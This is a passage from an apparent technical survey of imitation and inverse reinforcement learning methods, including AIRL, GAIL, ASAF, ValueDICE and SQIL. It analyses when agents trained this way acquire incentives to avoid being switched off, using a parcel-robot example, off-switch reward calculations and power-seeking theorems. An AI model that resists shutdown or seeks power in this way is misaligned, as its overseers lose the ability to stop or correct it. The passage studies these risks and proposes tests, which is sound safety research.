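under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must lead to one definite next state, and the dynamics must be *decomposable*. To check decomposability, link any two states that some third state can reach in a single step (the third may be one of the two), then follow chains of links. Every state must be connected to every other.

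The parcel robot fails this test. From the lobby it can reach the corridor or the off state, which links those two. But the corridor leads only to the lobby, and the off state leads only to itself, so nothing links the lobby to either. At γ = 0.9, we could subtract 1 from the reward in the lobby and add 0.9 in the corridor without changing any of the robot's choices. If we then moved the robot to a building where it could wait in either room, that adjustment would add 9 to the value of waiting in the corridor forever and subtract 10 from the value of waiting in the lobby forever. If the original building had let it wait, all the states would be linked and the problem would not arise. The robot also fails the first condition, because only the shortcut delivers a parcel at the desk, so its true reward depends on its action.

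When the conditions hold, an agent retrained on g has to plan. If the guard moves to the back corridor, an agent trained on the advantage still takes the long way and runs into him, while an agent trained on g looks for whatever route now gets parcels delivered. Engineers want this from a reusable reward, but it also lets the new agent use methods that appear in no demonstration, including ways of staying switched on if those serve the same end. The planning comes from the retraining, because the policy that AIRL trains alongside g still has the expert's behaviour as its best solution.

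### Random tables, a moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The agent started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 for each action it took from state 0. The state-only version recovered the true reward, apart from a constant that they removed before comparing. The version that also took actions as input produced a shaped reward.

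Fu and colleagues then tried two simulated tasks in which something changed after training. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. The expert went around a wall on the left, but in the test maze the way through was on the right. In the second, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. AIRL and GAN-GCL learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the changed one. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so they ran its trained policy directly in the changed environment. The table gives mean scores over five runs, where higher is better.

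| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Retrained on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

State-only AIRL did almost as well in the maze as training on the true reward. When the reward also depended on actions, AIRL scored about the same as the GAIL policy, and the agent headed for the now-blocked route. This fits the algebra above, in which an agent retrained on the advantage reproduces the expert's old choices.

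The disabled ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. No demonstration contained that gait, as the original ant had run sideways. The other methods did not get the disabled ant to move forwards. The crawling ant earned only about 41% as much reward as one trained on the true reward.

The comparison between the two AIRL versions is more informative about shaping than GAN-GCL's failure to transfer, because GAN-GCL performed badly even in the original environments. Both tasks also suit a state-only reward, since success means being at a target or moving forwards.

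Leaving actions out of the reward can reduce performance in ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for AIRL with actions, 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. On three other tasks, state-only AIRL came closer to the other two methods.

Fu and colleagues also note that the reward at the end of training tends to fit the latest policy's behaviour and "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies, so it may give poor guidance to a new agent starting from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. The proofs concern an ideal optimum and don't cover this problem.

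### When a recovered reward carries over

Fu and colleagues also state a broader theorem that doesn't assume each action has one definite outcome, but it seems to be too strong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an environment with two states and two actions, where being in the second state earns 1. The agent goes to the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. Its choices make no difference, so the expert acts at random. The opposite of the true reward, −1 for being in the second state, explains this behaviour equally well.

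Both rewards depend only on the state, and the environment is decomposable because either state can lead to both. Yet in a new environment that lets the agent stay in the second state, the agent does better by staying under the true reward and by leaving under the recovered one. The expert's behaviour can show which state it prefers only if it can choose between them, so linking the states through chance outcomes isn't enough.

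One remedy is to watch experts with the same reward in two environments. Earlier work showed that two suffice if a certain matrix built from their dynamics has high enough rank, but it assumed perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their example, in which one action has a very small effect. The rank condition holds, but the reversed reward still fits both experts almost perfectly, so a realistic number of demonstrations could not rule it out. They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. If the environments differ enough, a reward that fits both experts well transfers to any dynamics. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original.

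Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL from its critics in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and |S| the number of states. They conclude that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if P minus the identity matrix has rank |S| − 1. To show that linking states is not enough, they give a decomposable environment with three states. Two are absorbing, and the third leads to each of the three with probability one third, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

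The rank test isn't sufficient either. In the two-state environment where actions do nothing, P minus the identity has rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). Its rank is 1, as the test requires, but the reversed reward still fits. Averaging over the expert's actions discards the information about what each action does, which is what identifies a reward.

This also weakens the sequel, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) treat the unknown transition matrix as random and show that large random matrices pass the rank test with high probability. They infer that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not from AIRL itself. But any environment with two absorbing states, such as a finished task and an off switch, also fails the rank test. Engineers build such states on purpose, though purely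 random transitions would almost never produce them.

The experimental advice in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't depend on the rank test. The paper compares two reinforcement learning algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness. Recovering the reward with PPO and then retraining with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in three maze transfers and two ant transfers. Recovering the reward with SAC gave poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues show that SAC's bonus makes the recovered reward depend partly on the old policy, which they give as the reason. Their proof assumes that the expert maximizes plain reward while the learner also gets a bonus, so the dependence comes from this difference in objectives.

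*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that methods unable to distinguish shaped rewards also can't guarantee transfer to a different discount factor γ. If we recover a reward at γ = 0.99 and retrain an agent at 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and 0.09 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. When the recovered reward is the expert's advantage, Φ is the expert's value function, so the new agent gets extra reward for reaching states that the expert valued. The paper proves a similar impossibility result for transfer to new transition probabilities, which holds for a wide class of models of how the expert behaves.

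Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to collect the missing information with fewer demonstrations by letting the learner choose the environment for each one. The learner first cycles through all available environments, then requests demonstrations where it would learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. This needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In theory, the loss from using the recovered reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n over n rounds, however many environments are available. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal for it, with a known degree of randomness.

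### An off switch under each reward

In the earlier example, the expert accepts a shutdown request 90% of the time. If training scores the off state like any other, an agent retrained on the advantage, with the matching randomness bonus, also accepts 90% of the time in any new environment where the request looks the same.

A state-only reward explains the same behaviour differently. Under AIRL's model, 90% acceptance means that accepting is worth log 9, or about 2.20, more than continuing. If the agent moves to a building with more parcels, where continuing is worth 5 more than before, its acceptance rate falls to 9/(9 + e⁵), about 6%.

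This is correct if the expert weighed the two outcomes, because the expert would then also refuse more often in the busier building. But if the expert accepted because an operator asked, and would have done so however many parcels were waiting, the reward represents a rule as a preference that a large enough benefit can outweigh. A state-only reward could represent the rule only if the state recorded that the agent had ignored a request and the demonstrations showed the expert avoiding such states for reasons other than their consequences.

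The unknown constant causes a separate problem, even when g is otherwise perfect. The constant arises because f is split into two terms. Adding k to h in every state and (1 − γ)k to g leaves f unchanged. The discriminator's output and loss are then unchanged too, so training can't determine k.

Suppose the true reward is −0.1 per step, perhaps because the robot costs slightly more to run than its deliveries are worth. The original environment had no way to stop, so the expert did as well as it could. At γ = 0.99, AIRL might recover a reward of −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 per step, which corresponds to k = 50. With no way to stop, the extra 0.5 per step adds 50 to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

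Now give a new agent an off switch, and let being off count as 0.

| Reward per step | Running forever | Off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, −0.1 | −10 | 0 | Switch off |
| Recovered reward, 0.4 | 40 | 0 | Stay on |

The agent stays on although stopping is better under the expert's reward. Any constant above 0.1 has this effect. The opposite error is also possible. If the true reward is 0.1 and the constant is −0.5, running is worth −40, and the agent switches itself off when it should have kept working. Lowering γ doesn't help, because it shrinks the −10 and the 40 without changing their signs.

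This problem appears only when someone reuses the learned reward in an environment where episodes end, even if the imitation was flawless. The bias from the sign of the inner reward, by contrast, arises while a policy is learning to imitate. AIRL's proof is still correct, because it shows that the reward is recovered up to a constant, but that constant matters when endings count as zero.

If g also gave 0.5 per step for being off, off would be worth 50, and the agent would stop as it should. But g was never trained on the off state, so its output there could be anything. A more reliable fix is to let the expert choose between stopping and continuing in some of the demonstrations, and to fix both g and h at zero in the off state. Adding k to h everywhere else would then change f by −γk on the step into the off state, so the demonstrations would determine k. The recovered reward would have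 a meaningful zero, but this requires collecting demonstrations in which the expert sometimes stops.

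## Occupancy matching without a reinforcement learning step

GAIL and AIRL create pressure toward particular later states. If this pressure comes from their reinforcement learning loop rather than from their objective, removing the loop should remove it. Several methods proposed between 2019 and 2021 drop part of the loop, and only some of them still create the pressure.

### A discriminator made of two policies

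Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, remove the reinforcement learning step. Their method, ASAF, uses a discriminator that compares two policies. One is π_G, the frozen policy that produced the latest batch of trajectories. The other, π̃, is trainable. For a trajectory τ,

D(τ) = Π π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / [Π π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + Π π_G(aₜ|sₜ)],

where each product runs over the steps of the trajectory. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same for both policies and cancel.

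Training the discriminator can change only π̃, and the discriminator classifies best when π̃ gives every trajectory the same probability as the expert's policy does. At that optimum, π̃ is therefore the policy we want, whatever π_G was. ASAF copies π̃ into π_G, collects new trajectories and repeats. It has no reward, value function or discount factor.

A short calculation shows how close this is to BC. Write q̃ for the product of π̃'s action probabilities along a trajectory. The gradient of the classifier's objective is

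E_expert[(1 − D) ∇log q̃] − E_learner[D ∇log q̃].

At the start of each round, π̃ equals π_G, so D is 0.5 for every trajectory. The second term then averages to zero, because weighting the learner's own samples equally favors none of its actions on average. This leaves half of BC's gradient, so on average each round begins with an ordinary BC step. Later in the round, D varies between trajectories. All the actions in a trajectory share one D, so an early action's weight can then depend on later actions.

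### Whole trajectories and single steps

Barde and colleagues also tested a version that splits trajectories into windows, and a single-step version, ASAF-1, with D(s,a) = π̃(a|s)/(π̃(a|s) + π_G(a|s)). This formula is correct only if the learner and the expert visit states equally often, which Barde and colleagues acknowledge is false until the learner matches the expert. The error can be small. Suppose the expert takes the long way nine times in ten, while the learner takes it half the time and visits the lobby twice as often as the expert. Training π̃ to the optimum then gives the long way a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.9.

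A bigger limitation is that ASAF-1's discriminator cannot mark a state as unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the learner slips off the road, and one of ten actions takes it back. The expert never leaves the road, so training there only lowers D on the learner's own actions. If the learner has used all ten equally often, the discriminator does best by putting all of π̃'s probability on a single action, no matter which. GAIL favours the returning action at any γ above zero, but ASAF-1 does not. The learner's own data includes unfamiliar states but does not indicate which action to take in them, although the paper claims that also learning from this data lets ASAF-1 avoid BC's compounding errors.

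ASAF-1 nevertheless worked well. On six small control tasks with ten demonstrations each, all three versions quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL, AIRL and SQIL (described below) occasionally dropped in performance. On four simulated walking and running robots with 25 demonstrations, ASAF-1 did well throughout, and GAIL was inconsistent despite extensive tuning. The full-trajectory version struggled on the robots, which Barde and colleagues attribute to its need for several complete episodes per update. Saturation may also contribute. If π̃ gives each action 1.01 times the probability that π_G does, D exceeds 0.9999 after 1,000 steps, and the expert's trajectory then has almost no effect on the gradient.

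The main experiments include BC only on Pommerman, a bomb-laying video game, where BC and all three ASAF versions outperformed GAIL, AIRL and SQIL, so these results don't show that ASAF beats BC. In another test, ASAF-1 was given demonstrations from a simulated ant at five levels of skill and closely reproduced each level, including the poor ones, which suggests that it does imitate the demonstrator. ASAF-1 also has no reward whose sign could prolong or shorten an episode.

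ASQF, a variant in the paper's appendix, can be compared more directly with AIRL because it uses AIRL's discriminator unchanged. AIRL uses f as a reward, while ASQF converts it straight into a policy by dividing exp(f) for each action by the sum of exp(f) over all actions in that state. As in AIRL, the best f is log π_E plus the log of the state ratio d_E/d_π. That ratio is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels in the division.

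For the parcel robot at γ = 0.9, with an expert that takes the long way nine times in ten and a learner that takes it half the time, the numbers are:

| State and action | exp(f) | AIRL's inner reward | ASQF's next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, long way | 1.98 | 1.37 | 0.9 |
| Lobby, shortcut | 0.22 | −0.82 | 0.1 |
| Back corridor | 3.95 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Off | 0.44 | −0.82 | 1 |

AIRL's immediate rewards for the two routes differ by 2.20. Reinforcement learning adds the rewards that follow, which widens the gap to 7.0. ASQF uses only the immediate difference of 2.20, which is log(0.9/0.1). Its discriminator gives the off state a low score, but that score never affects the choice in the lobby. In practice, ASQF worked on small problems and failed on Pommerman, which has 960 inputs.

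### A value function instead of a reward

ValueDICE also has no explicit reward and no separate reinforcement learning algorithm, but it keeps the pressure. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, start from KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), the divergence that AIRL minimizes. They train the policy π to maximize, and a function ν(s,a) to minimize,

log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1 − γ) E_start[ν(s₀,a₀)].

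Here a′ and a₀ are actions the learner chooses, and ν(s′,a′) stands for an average over next states and actions. The usual formula for this divergence needs samples of the learner's behaviour. Writing its terms as ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′) avoids this, because along the learner's trajectory each γν(s′,a′) cancels the next step's ν, leaving only the value of ν at the start.

When ν is fully trained, its value at a state-action pair equals the discounted sum of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) from that pair onward. This is a Q-value with its sign reversed, and the policy learns to choose actions that make it low. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this is the same reinforcement learning problem as maximizing a reward of log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

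They illustrate the effect with states arranged in a ring, where the learner can move either way. The demonstrations cover only states 0, 1 and 2. From every other state, the trained policy heads for states 1 and 2, then alternates between them. BC can't learn to return from those other states because it has no data there.

For larger problems they mix in some of the learner's own experience, with a weight of 10%. This also trains ν on states outside the demonstrations, so the policy can learn to return from them. They show that the expert's policy remains the ideal solution. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that the mixing changes the original matching problem, and that ValueDICE's gradient estimates are biased. Both claims about the mixing can be true, because two objectives can have the same ideal solution and still rank imperfect policies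 differently.

### ValueDICE without new interaction

ValueDICE can also train on demonstrations alone. In the original experiments, it beat behavioral cloning (BC) in this setting with one demonstration per task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking ValueDice* that it then reduces to BC. Without interaction, the objective includes only states the expert visited, so it does not constrain the policy in other states.

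They prove part of this. For problems with finitely many states and actions and γ = 0, BC's solution is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions. For a related method that minimizes absolute differences between occupancies, BC's solution is the only optimal one, given one demonstration and a finite horizon. For ValueDICE with γ above zero, they have no proof and rely on the argument about unvisited states and on experiments in which training ValueDICE also lowered the BC loss.

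If ValueDICE and BC are so close, ValueDICE's better scores need another explanation, and Li and colleagues suggest that BC was overfitting. BC did well early in training and then got worse, and a small penalty on large network weights brought it level with ValueDICE. ValueDICE did poorly without its own regularization. A version with γ = 0 still beat unregularized BC, so the advantage did not require planning ahead. Regularization is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Kostrikov and colleagues had already given BC the same regularization as ValueDICE's policy. Li and colleagues' BC also output a single action instead of a distribution, a difference they found to matter.

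Li and colleagues also question how much interaction contributed to ValueDICE's published success. Given a complete demonstration, its learning curves looked much the same with and without interaction. Given ten demonstrations that kept only every twentieth step, ValueDICE failed even with interaction, while DAC succeeded. They attribute the failure to unstable optimization. ValueDICE's objective does push the policy toward familiar states, but the robot results are weak evidence that this contributed much to its performance.

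### One function for reward and policy

ValueDICE still trains two functions against each other, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, need only one, Q(s,a). It defines the policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), and also a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

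and the sum runs over actions. Training maximizes

E_expert[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)].

The function φ determines which divergence between occupancy measures the method minimizes. If φ(r) = r, the values of successive states cancel along the expert's trajectories, and the objective becomes E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)]. This is the average of log π(a|s), so the method is BC. A choice such as φ(r) = r − αr² also penalizes large rewards. Because r includes the value of the next state, this penalty makes the objective depend on the transition probabilities. Garg and colleagues prove that the resulting problem has the same solution as the adversarial one. They report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods on Atari games, using a third of the interaction with the environment.

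*SQIL* does the reverse of ASAF by keeping reinforcement learning and dropping the learned reward. It gives demonstrated transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's own transitions a reward of 0, with equal numbers of each in every training batch. The stated purpose is to give the learner an incentive to return to demonstrated states.

As the learner improves, SQIL also labels its expert-like transitions 0. If the learner's stored experience reflects its current policy, the average label for a state-action pair is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator. SQIL therefore creates much the same incentive as GAIL without training a classifier. At a perfect match, the average label is 0.5 for demonstrated pairs and 0 for others, so a demonstrated state has a value of up to 50 at γ = 0.99.

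In the earlier pause example, one of ten outputs ends a pause, and the demonstrations contain no pauses. Ending the pause at once is worth 49.5. Waiting one more step and then choosing at random is worth 45.0, if we ignore further pauses and the bonus for randomness.

The paper also shows that SQIL's gradient nearly matches that of BC with an added penalty on the size of the reward implied by Q. The penalty spreads high values from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them. A method can therefore start from the BC loss and still train a policy to seek out later states.

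### Every policy is optimal for some reward

IQ-Learn's formula assigns a reward to any Q, and so to any policy. Take a policy that gives every action some probability, and set Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so V(s) = log 1 = 0 everywhere, and the formula gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s).

With the usual bonus for randomness, π is the best policy for this reward at any γ and under any transition probabilities, just as the expert's policy was for the advantage reward in the previous section.

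The formula gives a reward for any Q. The SQIL paper states that a Q fitted with the BC loss does not generally correspond to any reward, but this can be true only if we exclude some rewards in advance. Without the bonus, any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal for a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest.

A cloned policy can be described as maximizing a long-run reward, log π, but this doesn't show that it has the same incentives as a policy trained with GAIL, because the description also fits an untrained network with random weights. In BC, log π is computed from the policy itself, so the reward changes whenever the policy does and gives no direction for changing the policy. GAIL holds the reward fixed during each policy update and adjusts the policy to increase it.

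A reward can still be a useful description of a trained network if it predicts behaviour in new situations, such as the building where the guard has moved to the back corridor. But we could test that prediction only by watching the robot there, because some reward would fit any behaviour.

### Which states the update takes into account

A better test for a long-horizon incentive is to keep the demonstrations and the current policy fixed, change where the learner's actions lead, and see whether the update favours different actions because of their new consequences. BC's update stays the same, but those of GAIL, ValueDICE and SQIL change when there is interaction and γ is above zero. GAIL at γ = 0 has an explicit reward and a reinforcement learning step but gives no credit for later states. A later section covers language-model training that works this way.

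ASAF shows why the test must be applied to the update as well as the stated objective. In theory, ASAF minimizes a divergence between whole trajectories, which depends on the states the learner visits, but its update treats each batch of the learner's trajectories as fixed data for a classifier. For ASAF-1, changing where actions lead would change which states appear in the next batch, but the update would not make an action more or less likely because of the state it led to.

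## What the power-seeking theorems imply for these learners

The test above shows whether an update takes an action's consequences into account, but not which consequences it favours or, in particular, whether it favours staying on. Several papers since 2019 prove that most reward functions favour staying on, in a precise sense of "most". Their theorems are about reward functions in general, so applying them to imitation learners requires checking their conditions one by one.

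### Counting rewards at a fork

Suppose the parcel robot comes to a fork. If it turns left, a guard switches it off for good. If it turns right, it enters a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it stays forever in whichever room it picks. The four lasting outcomes, being switched off or staying in one of the three rooms, have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step in some order, and the hallway has a reward of 0.

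At any γ above 0.75, the robot does best by heading for the outcome with the highest reward. The outcomes can be ranked by reward in 24 possible orders. Off comes first in six of them, so the robot should turn left in those six and right in the other 18.

A swapping argument gives the same count. If off comes first in an order and we swap its reward with that of one of the rooms, the robot should then turn right. There are three rooms, so each of the six orders that favour off yields three that favour staying on, and these 18 are all different.

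This tendency depends on γ. At γ = 0, the robot compares only off and the hallway. If we included the hallway in the shuffle by giving it a fifth value, the robot would choose off half the time.

The figure of 18 in 24 is a count of rewards and doesn't predict which outcome any one reward ranks highest. If a particular robot's reward ranks being off highest, that robot should turn left every time.

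### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general versions of this count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider optimal agents in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. They define "most" over the ways of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second.

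One of their results holds at every γ, but it needs a strict symmetry in which the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. The fork fails this condition because the robot reaches a room one step later than it would reach off. Another result covers the fork for agents that maximize average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. Such agents tend not to end up in a given state if there are others where they could stay. The robot can't leave the off state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

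The "power" in the title is the average, over a range of rewards, of the best return an agent can get from a state, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the return of the best policy from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Turner and colleagues also give an example where the move with more power is optimal for only a third of rewards, so acting optimally does not always mean seeking power.

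Real agents are seldom optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. Let p(X|θ) be the probability that a decision procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when we set its parameter to θ, which could be a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if n shuffles of θ exist such that

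- whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each of the n shuffles makes B more likely than A
- the shuffled parameters are all allowed, and no two of them coincide.

So at least n times as many shuffles favour B as favour A. At the fork, A is off, B is the three rooms and n is 3, which gives three quarters again. The condition holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected values of the available outcomes, including procedures that choose at random among good-enough outcomes and even those that pick the worst one. It fails for what Turner and Tadepalli call a "stubborn" procedure, which picks A whatever θ is.

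A learner must also be competent enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms cannot make it go there. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger algorithms to be more retargetable and therefore to have stronger power-seeking tendencies.

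*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection that training doesn't pick goals by shuffling. It assumes that an agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the training reward. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both compatible with training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

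Suppose the trained agent can either shut down or carry on, and both choices lead to states it never saw in training. The rewards of these states had no effect on training, so shuffling them gives another goal compatible with training, and the counting argument applies to the set of such goals. Let n be the number of states the agent can reach and revisit often enough that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. Then at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. At the fork, all three rooms meet this condition once γ exceeds 0.5.

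Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, the goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with training, the sets of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, γ is high, and the agent cannot return to any training state. Their argument also seems to require that the new states were unreachable during training, because otherwise a high reward there could have made a different action optimal in training.

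The ban on negative rewards matters because, under Krakovna and Kramar's way of counting, the sign of the rewards can matter more than the number of options. They count the reward for being off once, on arrival, but the reward for a room at every step. With rewards of 1 to 4 and γ = 0.99, being off is worth at most 3.96 and the best room at least 294, so survival bias returns and all 24 orders favour staying on, not just 18. If the rewards are −1 to −4 instead, being off is worth at least −3.96 and every room at most −98, so no order favours staying on, which is termination bias.

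### One policy step on a frozen discriminator

During a policy update, GAIL holds the discriminator fixed, so the inner reward is an ordinary reward function. With γ at 0.97 or more, the theorems' far-sightedness premise holds. If training continued on this fixed reward until the policy was optimal, swapping the rewards for the off state and a room would change which way the robot turns, which the theorems also require.

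But a single step falls short of that optimum. The update values the hallway by what the current policy would do next. An untrained robot picks a room at random, so turning right is worth the average of the three rooms, not the best of them. With rewards of 1 to 4, off beats that average whenever its own reward is 3 or 4, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. The first step therefore has no overall tendency toward staying on. The number of orders that favor staying on rises to 18 only as the robot learns to pick the best room, because having more rooms helps only if the policy can choose well among them.

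The premise about shuffled rewards fails more seriously, because the discriminator's scores depend on the demonstrations. Suppose the expert turns left 70% of the time and goes to each room 10% of the time, and training scores the off state like any other. The untrained robot turns left half the time and goes to each room about 17% of the time. With GAIL's reward and a perfect discriminator, the scores are:

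| Learner turns left | Reward for off | Reward for each room | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.47 | Left |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| 90% | 0.58 | 1.39 | Right |

The off state scores higher than the rooms whenever the robot chooses it less often than the expert does. This is true whether there are three rooms or one. To swap the scores of the off state and a room, we would have to change the demonstrations or the learner.

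To apply the theorems here, someone would have to show that discriminators trained on realistic demonstrations tend to score the off state below some other state the learner can reach, and that policy training exploits this before the discriminator adapts. Survival bias is one such case: if the logs stop at shutdown and the inner reward is always positive, staying on is better under every possible order of the rooms. That result is stronger than anything the theorems give, but it comes from leaving out the off state.

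### An imitator that has converged

Once GAIL matches the expert, the robot turns left 70% of the time, just as the imitator in the earlier off-switch example accepts 90% of requests. Giving the training procedure an extra reward function and shuffling its values doesn't change the result, because the procedure never uses that function. No shuffle makes an ideal imitator more likely to stay on than to switch off, so, like Turner and Tadepalli's stubborn procedure, it is not retargetable.

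Demonstrations can retarget an imitator, but "most" then means most relabellings of the expert's records, and nobody picks an expert that way.

The power-seeking argument doesn't work for the inner reward either. When the learner matches the expert exactly, this reward is constant over the states the expert visits, and permuting a constant reward doesn't change it. Every available outcome is then equally good, so counting permutations favours neither seeking power nor avoiding it.

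These points apply only in states the expert visited. In other states, matching occupancy measures does not determine the policy, and Krakovna and Kramar's argument could apply. Suppose the trained network has learned a goal and encounters a shutdown button for the first time. Goals that fit all the demonstrated behaviour may differ on whether to press the button, and under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, most of them favour not pressing it.

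However, the theorem doesn't distinguish GAIL from BC, because the training-compatible goal set depends only on what the agent does in the training states. If a cloned policy and a GAIL policy act identically there, the same goals are compatible with both. For the theorem to support a worry specific to adversarial imitation, someone would have to show that the reinforcement learning step makes a network more likely to learn a goal at all, or to learn one that favours staying on. The theorem doesn't address either possibility.

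Demonstrations that include shutdowns weaken the argument further, since it needs off to be a state the agent never saw in training.

### A learner stopped before convergence

In practice, training usually stops short of the ideal, so this case is the most common. It is also the hardest to analyse. The inner reward is not flat, and the updates still give weight to later states, but the policy is not optimal for the current reward or any earlier one, because the discriminator kept changing.

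Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure has a tendency in the limit of unlimited training, it also has that tendency after some finite amount of training. They would apply this to algorithms that approach the best policy for a fixed reward. An imitator approaches the expert's policy, which may not have the tendency, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect or rule out the tendency in a partly trained imitator.

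At the fork, turning left switches the learner off. A learner that starts by turning left 50% of the time and approaches the expert's 70% will stay on more often than the expert if training stops early, but only because it began with random behaviour. If the expert turned left 20% of the time, the same learner would switch off more often than the expert.

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between choosing a random destination and choosing a random turn at each step. A robot that picks a random destination and navigates to it usually stays on, because most destinations require it. A robot that instead returned to the fork after every delivery and turned at random would still be on after ten visits in only about one in a thousand runs. Early in training, a policy is closer to this second kind of randomness.

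In between, the learner's behavior depends on how fast the discriminator adapts, whether performance oscillates and when the engineer stops training, none of which the theorems cover. An experiment could test directly whether early stopping biases learners toward staying on. It would train many learners on demonstrations that include shutdowns, stop training at different times and compare the learners' shutdown rates with the expert's. If early stopping did cause this bias, the learners would fall below the expert's rate more often than they exceeded it, including when they started above it. Repeating the runs with γ = 0 would show whether credit for later states caused the bias.

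### An agent retrained on a recovered reward

The theorems apply most directly when someone uses a reward recovered by AIRL to train an agent in a new environment. The reward is then fixed, and the agent is trained to maximize long-run return, with nothing pulling it back toward the demonstrations. If the recovered reward depends only on the state, it also has the form that Turner and colleagues assume. The agent can therefore take full advantage of its options, and swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and another lasting outcome can change whether it shuts down.

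The premise that still fails is that every permutation of the reward across states is equally likely, because the demonstrations constrain the reward in states the expert visited. If the expert often switched off when it could have carried on, an accurately recovered reward gives switching off a high value, and adding states the expert would have liked less doesn't change the agent's choice.

The reward network's output is arbitrary in states that neither the expert nor the learner visited. This resembles Krakovna and Kramar's setting, except that here we know a reward function exists and that the agent's training maximizes it, so we don't have to assume that a network has formed a goal. If the off state and the three rooms are all unvisited, and we have no information about how the network scores them, a reasonable starting estimate is a three in four chance that the robot stays on.

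We usually know something about the learned reward, because AIRL lowers the reward in states that the learner reaches and the expert doesn't. If the learner often ended up in the off state during the original training, and the demonstrations contain no shutdowns, the network has probably learned to give that state a low score. A retrained agent then has a reason to avoid shutdown even if only one other outcome is available. If the demonstrations include the off state but not the other outcomes, the agent may prefer to switch off. If the new environment's code gives zero reward after an episode ends, the unknown constant in AIRL's reward can by itself determine whether the agent avoids shutdown.

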